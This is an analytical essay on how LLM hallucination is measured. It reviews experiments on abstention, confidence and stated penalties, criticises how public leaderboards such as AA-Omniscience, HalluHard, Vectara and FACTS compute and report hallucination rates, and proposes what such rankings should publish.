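The term δ measures miscalibration, defined here as the difference between how often the training text and the model's own text fall above the cutoff. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because, whenever δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

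A further theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let N be the number of training examples, s the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data, and E now the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The share s matters because, by an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday examples occur once, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. Kalai and colleagues can then treat the right answers to these questions as if they were drawn at random after training. The model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know", but this would raise δ because such answers would be more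 common in its output than in the text it learned to imitate.

The formula is informative only when there is a lot of training data. With s = 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, it gives an error rate of at least about 18% for 100 million training examples, but only 8% for one million.

This theorem explains why hallucinations occur, but it does not imply that models differ in a general tendency to produce them. The minimum error rate depends on the kind of fact and is near zero for facts that appear many times in training data, such as country capitals. This minimum applies to models before later training, which can teach them to abstain. Rare facts also do not explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references, even though published works tend to be mentioned repeatedly.

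### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Later training reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores counteract this by rewarding guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its rubric may still score "I don't know" at 3 or 4 out of 10 and an otherwise fair response with hallucinations at 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to show how judging models by accuracy affects developers' choices. A model answers each question twice and checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from 28% to 9% of all questions but also lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who selected models by accuracy would reject it.

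### Four models under stated penalties

The experiment also covered GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the plain questions, then the same questions with a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points per error. With a penalty of 0, the prompt included an instruction to always make a best guess.

The published scores give the error rates on the plain questions. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lowers a model's score by exactly its share of wrong answers, provided the answers stay the same. They did, since according to *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the study's code, the researchers collected these answers once and rescored them. All figures below are shares of all questions, calculated from rounded scores:

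| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong with the agreement check | Wrong when told to guess, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 9% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 20% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 15% | 51% |

The models' ranking changes across conditions. Claude has the second-lowest error rate on the plain questions but the highest with the agreement check. About two-thirds of its errors passed the check, compared with a third for each of the other models. Claude had declined many questions, so its remaining errors may have been ones it repeats consistently. It would probably also have the highest error rate when told to guess. The last column assumes that the models never abstained under that instruction, so the true rates could be lower.

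Stating a penalty of 1 also changed the models' ranking. When the prompt did not mention the penalty, Gemini scored 0.43, Claude 0.07, GPT-5 0.05 and Grok 0.02. When it did, Gemini scored 0.46, Grok 0.22, GPT-5 0.18 and Claude 0.14. Every model's score rose, but Grok moved up from last place to second and Claude fell from second place to last.

These scores alone do not give the error rates under a stated penalty. A score of 0.14 could mean 40% right and 26% wrong, or 20% right and 6% wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the required confidence in every case but one. Yet without the safeguard, the models still did not abstain enough. Every model's score was negative at penalties of 3 and 9, which means that more than 25% of its attempted answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than 10% at a penalty of 9.

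Kalai and colleagues say this was not a controlled comparison of models, because they used default settings and did not equalize costs. *Reproducing the experiments* lists query costs of about $154 for Claude and $950 for Grok. Prices per word differ, but the models may also have reasoned for very different lengths of time. The guide also lists GPT-5.2 where the article names GPT-5. The results show that the order of these four systems can change, but they are weak evidence about which developer's models hallucinate most.

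### One instruction that nearly closes a gap

Kalai and colleagues give complete results for two smaller OpenAI models, both with and without the instruction to guess:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain question** | | |
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| **Told to guess** | | |
| Correct | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
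| Abstained | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The difference in error rates falls from 56 points to less than 3. The order stays the same, but almost all of the original gap came from differences in willingness to answer, which one added instruction could change.

This comparison also shows that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. On the plain questions, it was right on 43% of its attempts. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy across all questions rose by only 5.8 points. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. The knowledge-first tree therefore describes it better than a model in which abstention is unrelated to being right.

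The abstention rate varies even without a special instruction. OpenAI earlier reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions. The rate here was 63% for what appears to be the same model, perhaps because the settings differed.

### Temperature changes more than caution

Cacioli tested whether raising a model's temperature would change only its criterion. Changing the rewards in perception experiments has roughly this effect on people, who become more willing to report a signal but no better at detecting it. Three small models each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials.

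The prediction failed because raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion but also made the models' log-probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146 across the six combinations of model and question set. Accuracy fell at the same time, from 59.2% to 33.6% for the base version of Llama-3-8B on trivia questions. Cacioli attributes the better separation to a wider spread of log-probabilities, not to better knowledge. Temperature changes the answer that the model then evaluates, whereas changing the reward in a perception experiment leaves the stimulus the same.

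On the trivia questions, the models kept the same order, at least on AUROC, at each of the five temperatures for which Cacioli tabulates results. The base Llama model was first, its instruction-tuned version second and Mistral third. With only three models, this is modest support for a stable difference.

Cacioli tried system prompts that encouraged caution or boldness and found no graded shift in the criterion. The cautious prompt made the instruction-tuned Llama refuse 10.6% of questions and Mistral 8.0%, but it slightly reduced how well their log-probabilities separated right from wrong answers. Small models may follow such prompts badly, so this result can't be assumed to hold for the frontier models that responded to stated penalties.

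### Self-monitoring across subjects

A companion study by Cacioli (2026), *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, adds Gemma-2-9B and extends the data to 224,000 trials. It measures how much of the information that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones is available in the model's confidence. It uses the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, where meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. The ratio is 1 when confidence retains all of this information and lower when some is lost.

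At temperature 1, Mistral had the highest d′ (1.60) but the lowest ratio (0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.94). The other three models had ratios close to 1. The ratios also varied by subject:

| Subject | Llama-3 Instruct | Llama-3 base | Mistral | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and politics | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Arts and literature | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| Geography | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 1.51 |
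| Science and technology | 0.79 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.81 |

If these differences are real, no model is better than the others at monitoring itself in every subject. Gemma has the highest ratio in three subjects and one of the lowest in science. But the study's preregistered standard required a significant difference between subjects in at least two models, and only Mistral had one.

The order of the models also changed with temperature. At 0.3, the instruction-tuned Llama had the highest ratio (1.12) and Gemma the lowest (0.86). At 1.0, Gemma and the base Llama tied for the highest (1.05). Some of this change could be sampling error, since the intervals at temperature 1 extend about 0.1 on either side.

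The meaning of the ratio is also uncertain. Cacioli calculates both d′ and meta-d′ from the same log-probabilities, so a ratio other than 1 may partly reflect the shape of their distributions. Mistral, the model with the lowest ratio, also has the most unequal spreads. As evidence that the ratio is useful in practice, Cacioli notes that Gemma was right on 77.4% of the more confident half of its answers, compared with 70.7% for Mistral. But Gemma was also more accurate overall (60% against 43%), which could explain its lead.

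### Changing a model's internal confidence

If low confidence causes abstention, changing a model's confidence should change its hallucination rate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, one of them correct, so a wrong choice is a closed-book factual error.

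GPT-4o first answered 1,000 questions without an option to abstain and got 36.3% wrong. When the researchers added the option and urged caution, its errors fell to 13.4% of all questions, and it abstained on 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, so most of the drop in errors came from answering fewer questions. The confidence measured in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second much better than question difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

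For the intervention, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activations are open to researchers. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average over 25 on which its preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered 500 other questions:

| | Strongest push toward low confidence | Strongest push toward high confidence |
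|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Correct when it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | About 14% | About 43% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. The intervention tripled the hallucination rate on the same questions, while accuracy on attempted questions fell by less than six points.

This is strong evidence that an internal signal controls the model's willingness to answer, but that signal may not be only confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the abstention option, so the difference they injected could include a direct preference for abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of those shifts includes the probability of the abstention option, which is nearly the same as the outcome they are explaining.

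In a final experiment, the prompt told four models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Abstention depended on both the threshold and the confidence measured beforehand, but their relative effect varied by model. Raising confidence by one point had the same effect as lowering the threshold by 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. GPT-4o also tended toward abstaining. At 80% confidence, it should have answered at any threshold below 80% under the instruction, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

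Gemma's result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%, so its figure of 0.66 describes its behavior under a prompt selected for getting it to abstain.

### Abstentions that an extra option triggers

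A model may also abstain more when the stakes stay the same. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems in which a conclusion was true or false given the premises. These problems test reasoning from a supplied text, so the results concern abstention, not factual hallucination.

When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. Relabeling the options as A, B and C made little difference. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, so the extra option triggered abstention whatever its name. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

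Adding the same option to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect. The contrast is hard to interpret because the questions differed in content as well as format. In the original logic data sets, "Unknown" is the correct answer when the premises do not settle the conclusion, so a third option may suggest that some of the questions are of this kind.

Ling and colleagues argue that the models could often solve the problems on which they abstained. Without the extra option, they got about 66% of those problems right. But guessing between true and false would give 50%, so models that could solve about a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would also score about 66%. Much of the abstention may therefore have reflected real uncertainty.

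The three models ranked in the same order on both logic data sets. GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" most often (69.4% and 22.2%), followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash (42.4% and 19.4%) and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (38.6% and 15.4%). Models may therefore differ consistently in their willingness to answer on one kind of task, even though how often each one answers varies greatly between the data sets.

A similar cue may have contributed to GPT-4o's high abstention rate in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. They warned the model in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

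### A movable policy or a response curve

These experiments can be read as evidence against a trait. A single instruction raised the share of questions GPT-5-mini answered wrongly from 21% to 77% without changing what the model knew, and a buyer could do the same in a system prompt. On that reading, the hallucination rate reflects the model's instructions rather than a trait.

But a rate that changes with circumstances can still reflect a stable disposition. People guess more on exams that do not penalize errors, yet some remain more willing to guess than others. The changes in the models' ranking are a more serious problem for the idea of a single trait. Claude could not have gone from the second-lowest error rate to the highest if one tendency had risen or fallen equally in all models.

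On the other reading, the trait is the whole response curve, which shows how a model's error rate changes with the stakes. In the invented example, the curves of the rule-following model and the fixed-threshold model cross, and that crossing is part of the description. A curve also reflects knowledge, since a model that knows more has fewer errors to avoid. To isolate the disposition, a researcher would compare each model's curve with the best one its knowledge allows. The weights that Kumaran and colleagues estimated, from 0.66 to 1.80, are a step toward this because they describe how a model uses the confidence it has.

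No experiment here establishes that such curves are stable. Kumaran and colleagues estimated theirs from one set of questions, and Gemma's curve was nearly flat under one wording and steep under another. The direction of the error may also depend on the test. GPT-4o was too cautious on multiple-choice questions, while the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested were too bold on free-text ones. The two tests used different models, so either the model or the format could be the cause. A convincing study would estimate each model's curve on one set of questions and use it to predict the errors on another set, with the stakes worded differently.

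For now, the curve is a better description than a single error rate, but it depends on the style of prompt as well as the model. Kalai and colleagues point out that users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers, so the error rate without stated stakes is still useful to people who will use the model that way. That rate is one point on the curve, and the models may rank differently for a hospital or law firm that tells them to answer only when they are nearly certain.

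## What public hallucination leaderboards show

A public leaderboard reports one point on each model's response curve, under the instructions the board's operator chose. The four boards that were prominent in late 2026 set different tasks and divide errors by different totals, so their percentages are not on the same scale.

### Four boards and their tasks

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall without tools. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' account of its methods. Each model answers each question once, and OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

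*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations in which the model must cite sources. It starts from 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Each conversation has three rounds, and a second language model reads each reply and writes the next question. Outside coding, the grading program samples five claims per response, looks up the cited sources, and checks that each source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

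Vectara, which builds document-search software for businesses, has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023 that tests models' summaries of supplied articles. It later replaced the articles with a larger and harder set. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's guide to the leaderboard, *Hallucination Leaderboard*.

Google's FACTS suite combines four tests: recall, questions with web search, answers grounded in a supplied document, and questions about images. Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 examples and kept a private set, which the data-science site Kaggle uses to run the leaderboard.

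| Board | Task | What the score divides by | Grader | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall | Non-correct responses | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,000 questions |
| HalluHard | Conversation with citations | Claims checked (responses, for coding) | Program that reads the cited sources | 950 opening questions |
| Vectara | Summary of an article | Summaries | HHEM-2.3, a detection model | Over 7,700 articles |
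| FACTS | Recall, search, documents, images | All examples (reports accuracy) | Language models | 3,513 public examples and a private set |

Unlike the other leaderboards, FACTS uses average accuracy as its headline score, which does not separate errors from abstentions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* highlights a separate "hedging rate" that partly makes up for this. It also notes that Google made the benchmark and has the top model on it.

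HalluHard's follow-up questions depend on the model's own earlier replies, so two models share only the opening questions. A model that gives a bold first answer may get harder follow-ups than one that gives a vague answer. These differences in difficulty can affect the models' ranking as well as their scores.

Automatic grading also limits the Vectara board. Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) cites the limitations of existing hallucination detectors as the reason for building a second grader, FaithJudge, a language model that judges new outputs using hallucinations people have already labeled.

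### The top model's 57%

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third lowest, at 8%.

The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67%, so it was wrong on about 12% and gave partial answers or abstained on the other 9%. Its three hallucination rates are therefore about 12% of all questions, 13% of attempts (excluding partial answers) and 57% of responses that weren't correct. Because the published figures are rounded, the last rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

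This third rate can rise when a model learns more, even if it makes no additional errors. Suppose Fable 5.2 answered 1,000 questions with 790 right, 120 wrong and 90 neither right nor wrong. If it then learned the answers to ten questions on which it used to abstain, it would have 800 right, 120 wrong and 80 neither. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the denominator would shrink from 210 to 200.

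The effect also reaches the firm's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to the share of non-correct responses that are not errors. In the example, the two parts together fall slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00, when they should rise.

A model that knows almost nothing can also have a very low hallucination rate. On the September 2026 board for the original version of the test by Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can reach 1% only by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

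### How far the boards agree

The original papers cannot be used to compare the newest models across leaderboards, because the FACTS paper dates from December 2025 and the HalluHard paper from early 2026, months before Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 came out. Four models from 2025 can be compared if each FACTS test is treated as a separate leaderboard.

The FACTS columns below give accuracy in percent from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). The AA-Omniscience column gives only the order of the models, combined from two Artificial Analysis lists for the benchmark's original version. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the later list, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 56%.

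| Model | AA-Omniscience recall (rank) | FACTS recall | FACTS search | FACTS documents | FACTS images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |

Rank correlations (Spearman's ρ) calculated from this table are:

| | FACTS recall | FACTS search | FACTS documents | FACTS images |
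|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience recall | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| FACTS recall | | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| FACTS search | | | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| FACTS documents | | | | 0.8 |

The ten correlations average 0.1, but four models are far too few for any one of them to be reliable. Two random orderings of four models have a correlation of 0.8 or stronger, positive or negative, a third of the time. All five columns also measure correct answers, so even a reliable result would be about accuracy rather than hallucination.

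Individual pairs of models are more informative, because FACTS publishes 95% intervals of about two points on the recall, search and document tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5 on supplied documents and 13.8 points lower on search, and the intervals do not overlap in either case. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on recall and 20 points higher on search, but 5 points lower on documents. OpenAI's o3 was even more uneven, scoring 36.2 on documents, more than 18 points below Grok 4. Yet its overall score of 52.0 implies an average of about 57 on the other three tests, compared with 53 for Grok 4.

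These reversals arise because the tests set different tasks. A model can recall many facts and still add details that a document doesn't support, as we would expect if hallucination were several traits. That explanation fits less well when the two recall tests disagree. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores above Grok 4 and GPT-5 on one and below both on the other, although all three models answer from memory in each. The questions do come from different sources. The FACTS recall test uses Wikipedia as its standard of truth, while AA-Omniscience draws on academic and industry sources.

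Access to web search can affect hallucination rates more than the choice of model. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports HalluHard rates for Claude Opus 4.5 of about 30% with search and 60% without it, a difference of about 30 points. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a rate of 38.2%, about 8 points higher than Opus 4.5 with search.

In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that search reduced references to nonexistent sources, but models still often attributed claims to real sources that did not contain them, especially when the source was a research paper in PDF form. Models also tended to abstain when asked about invented items but to make up details about obscure real ones. A leaderboard built only from invented items would miss these errors about real items.

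### The October 2026 revision as an experiment

On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published with the original version, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. Running the same models on both versions shows how much the choice of questions affects scores when the task, format and operator stay the same.

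Net scores fell by an average of 2 points but a median of only 0.6, so a minority of models' scores must have fallen much further than the rest. Artificial Analysis describes the new scores as mostly aligned with the old ones and attributes the falls to the new question set, not to any change in the models.

This is reassuring about the net score but says less about the hallucination rate, since the comparison that the firm published uses net scores. The two measures respond differently to the removal of easy questions. Suppose a model takes 1,000 questions and the operator then deletes 200 that every model answers correctly:

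| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, abstained | 600, 240, 160 | 400, 240, 160 |
| Net score | 36 | 20 |
| Error share of all questions | 24% | 30% |
| Error share of attempts | 29% | 38% |
| Error share of non-correct responses | 60% | 60% |

The last rate does not change, because its denominator excludes correct answers. Net scores actually fell far less than in this example, so either few questions were that easy or the other changes offset their removal.

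Correcting faulty answer keys has the opposite effect. If the key was wrong on 30 questions that a model answered correctly, correcting it turns 30 supposed errors into correct answers and lowers the rate in the example from 60% to 57%. A model that abstained on those questions does not benefit, so correcting the key can favor models that answer more readily.

Because the firm made all these changes at once, the averages cannot show the effect of each one. A cleaner experiment would score the models' saved answers four times: on the old test, without the easy questions, without the published ones, and with the corrected key.

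In September, GPT-6 Astra led the original version with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. In the October announcement, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 1.1 with 48. Opus 5.5 was not in the top three in September, but the firm may not have tested it yet, so the change of leader is not evidence of a reordering either.

Artificial Analysis also compared net scores on the private questions in version 1.1 with those on a new public subset, and found a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models. Part of this agreement is by design, because the firm adjusted the public subset to match the private questions on accuracy and hallucination rates. The models also range from very weak to very strong, which raises any correlation, and differences in knowledge alone could produce most of this one.

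The test's grader also changed twice in 2026, which received less attention. Gemini 3 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash in January, and GPT-5.6 Luna replaced it in August. When announcing the August switch, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. But the hallucination component made up only 4% of the index at the time, so if nothing else changed, a hallucination rate could have shifted by up to 25 points without moving the index by more than one. The published figure can't rule out a shift that large, though it is unlikely, because the firm chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment and grading short answers against a key leaves little room for interpretation.

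### "Model X hallucinates N% of the time"

In November 2026, the news site Auton AI News reported that Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" (Voss, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, 2026). The figure is the share of Carbon's non-correct responses that were wrong answers, but Voss treats it as a share of all factual questions. Voss also reports that Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers made up at most 0.042 × 55% ≈ 2.3% of all questions.

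Misreading the rate as a share of questions overstates this model's errors almost twofold. The overstatement is larger for models that know more. For Fable 5.2, whose rate is 57%, it is almost fivefold.

Artificial Analysis, which runs the board, words the claim more carefully, giving the test, the effort setting and roughly what the denominator is. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for Sol, both at maximum effort, and explains that the rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

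A claim of this form needs all of those details because "model X" can refer to several entries on these boards. AA-Omniscience lists the same model separately at different effort settings. One entry on the September board was a system of two models, Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The claim also needs a date. In March 2026, the board listed Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus with hallucination rates of 0%. Yet Jackson and colleagues had given Claude 4.1 Opus a net score of 4.8. If it had given no wrong answers, that score would mean it had answered only 4.8% of the questions correctly and left the rest unanswered. The zeros are probably due to missing data rather than an absence of wrong answers.

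With these details, the board supports a claim about its own questions, but not the general claim that a model "hallucinates N% of the time", because no board samples from everything that users ask. Voss cites a rate of 7% for GPT-5.4 on Vectara's board, while GPT-5.5 had 86% on AA-Omniscience. The models differ, but most of that gap must come from the task and the denominator.

### "X hallucinates less than Y"

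Comparisons between models are more reliable, since the models answer the same questions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy, 57%.

Opus 4.7 also hallucinated less than GPT-5.5 on this test when wrong answers are measured as a share of all questions. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.86 × 43 = 37% of all questions. Opus 4.7 would have been wrong on at most 36% even if it got nothing right, and on far fewer at any realistic accuracy. As a share of attempts, Opus 4.7 also had fewer wrong answers if its accuracy was above about 36%. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference, because a rate based on two or three thousand non-correct responses has a standard error of only about one point.

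Small gaps are harder to resolve, and increasingly so as models improve, because the rate is calculated only over questions a model fails to answer correctly. Fable 5.2 had only about 630 of these out of 3,000, so its rate of 57% has a 95% margin of about 4 points before any allowance for rounding. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol each had 900 non-correct responses, the margin on the difference between them would be about 4.6 points, more than the 4 points that separate them. Version 1.1 also halved the number of questions, and each model is tested only once. Zheng and Yang found reversals among close pairs on capability benchmarks, which is another reason to treat such models as tied.

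Even a large gap between models holds only for the conditions tested. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5 and Grok 4 on the plain SimpleQA questions but more with the agreement check. To claim that one model hallucinates less than another in general, a researcher would need to find the models in the same order on several kinds of task and under several sets of instructions, and no single leaderboard varies both.

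### "This developer's models hallucinate less"

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, it announced that "Claude sweeps the hallucination leaderboard" and attributed Anthropic's lead in the net score to low hallucination rates. Claude also did well in other tests of models from that period. Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest hallucination rate on HalluHard. On the plain SimpleQA questions used by Kalai and colleagues, errors made up about 48% of Opus 4.5's non-correct responses, compared with 86% for GPT-5, 92% for Grok 4 and 97% for Gemini 3 Pro.

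A year later the pattern no longer held. Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of about 73%, calculated from its accuracy and net score on the September 2026 board. That was twice the rate of Opus 4.7 on the same version of the test, though under a different grader. Google's rate instead fell, from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon on version 1.1. The two versions of the test are not strictly comparable, but the 46-point drop is far larger than the revision's effect on the typical net score.

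So models from one developer have differed as much as models from rival developers do. The policy account predicts this, since a developer can change how readily its models answer from one release to the next. Fable's high rate may also come partly from its knowledge, because the questions it answers correctly drop out of the denominator and those that remain are mostly the hardest.

A claim about a developer needs several models from each company, a comparison at equal knowledge, and questions that work alike across model families. AA-Omniscience includes several models from each company. Its questions may not work alike across families, however, because an automated agent built on a language model generated those in the original version. If the operator then removes questions as too easy based on particular models' answers, those models are put at a slight disadvantage. Nobody outside the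 firm can check for either effect without the models' answers to each question. In November 2025, the leaderboard supported a narrower claim, that the Claude models then on sale guessed less often on this test.

### What the boards do well

Large differences between models tend to replicate across tests. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the FACTS recall test, on SimpleQA among the four models that Kalai and colleagues compared, and on AA-Omniscience in March 2026. Three organizations wrote these questions separately, so chance or a peculiar question set is unlikely to explain the result. Late-2025 Claude models also had a low share of errors among their non-correct responses on more than one test. The next generation did not keep this low share, which reflects a change in the models rather than a flaw in the leaderboards.

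Private questions are also a strength, because a developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. When Artificial Analysis dropped its 600 public questions, the median change was small, so there is no sign that models had gained much by memorizing them. This evidence is weak, because the new questions could have masked such an effect. However, DEV.co points out that Vectara's articles are not public and that the downloadable version of its grader may perform differently from the one used for the leaderboard. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the ranking or look for flawed items.

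The best argument for task-specific leaderboards is that many readers don't need to measure a trait. A company that wants article summaries needs to know how often a model misreports an article, which is close to what Vectara's leaderboard measures. The company doesn't need to know whether the same model invents birthdays. For legal work, Artificial Analysis runs 120 private tasks from the legal software company Harvey, and a document that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

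A buyer can also combine the counts by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the value of a right one. Per 1,000 AA-Omniscience questions, Fable 5.2 gives about 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, if Voss's figures are correct, gives at least 450 right and at most 23 wrong. Even in the worst case for Carbon, it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than about 3.5 right answers do good (340/97). Someone who checks every answer anyway would choose Fable. To make these choices, buyers need more than the single rate by which the board ranks the models, but they don't need to know which model has the stronger tendency to hallucinate.

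This defense works only when the leaderboard's task resembles the buyer's. HalluHard shows how easily the two can differ, since a firm that deploys Opus 4.5 without web search should expect about twice the hallucination rate of one that deploys it with search.

### What a ranking should publish

Artificial Analysis has tried one alternative to a single rate. In AA-Omniscience-Decision, a variant for models that choose from fixed options, Artificial Analysis uses the probability p that a model gives to its chosen answer. With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question scores

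50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²).

A right answer at 90% confidence scores 99.5 and a wrong one 9.5. At 20% confidence, the scores are 68 and 48. The formula amounts to setting a confidence threshold t, letting the model answer only if its confidence p exceeds t, awarding 1 − t points for a right answer and deducting t for a wrong one, and averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A threshold of 75% corresponds to the penalty of 3 in the experiments with stated penalties. The score rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, without favoring one level of caution.

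It has limits as a general solution. Many chatbots do not report usable probabilities, free-text answers have no fixed options, and an average over all thresholds hides whether two models' curves cross. A single number also still mixes knowledge with judgment about that knowledge. For an ordinary leaderboard, a defensible minimum would be:

1. The counts of correct, wrong and abstained responses, with partial answers separate. Readers can then calculate whichever rate suits them.
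2. The result for every model on every item. Private tests can replace the questions with code numbers and still give their topic and date, which would let outsiders fit item response models and calculate reliability without seeing the questions.
3. Intervals for each rate and for the differences between neighboring models. These have to allow for related items. HalluHard checks up to 15 claims per conversation outside coding, and if such claims correlated at 0.2, the 15 would count as about four independent ones.
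4. Repeated runs on at least a sample of models, and regrading of the same answers by a second judge. Artificial Analysis already draws on a panel of three judges for its test of office work, partly to reduce bias toward models from a judge's own family, but uses one grader for AA-Omniscience.
5. The full instructions, the effort setting, the tools and any fallback model, with results under at least one other instruction, such as a stated penalty for errors.
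6. A check across model families. The operator would score every family on questions that nobody had selected by looking at models' answers, compare models with similar knowledge, and report which differences between families remain.

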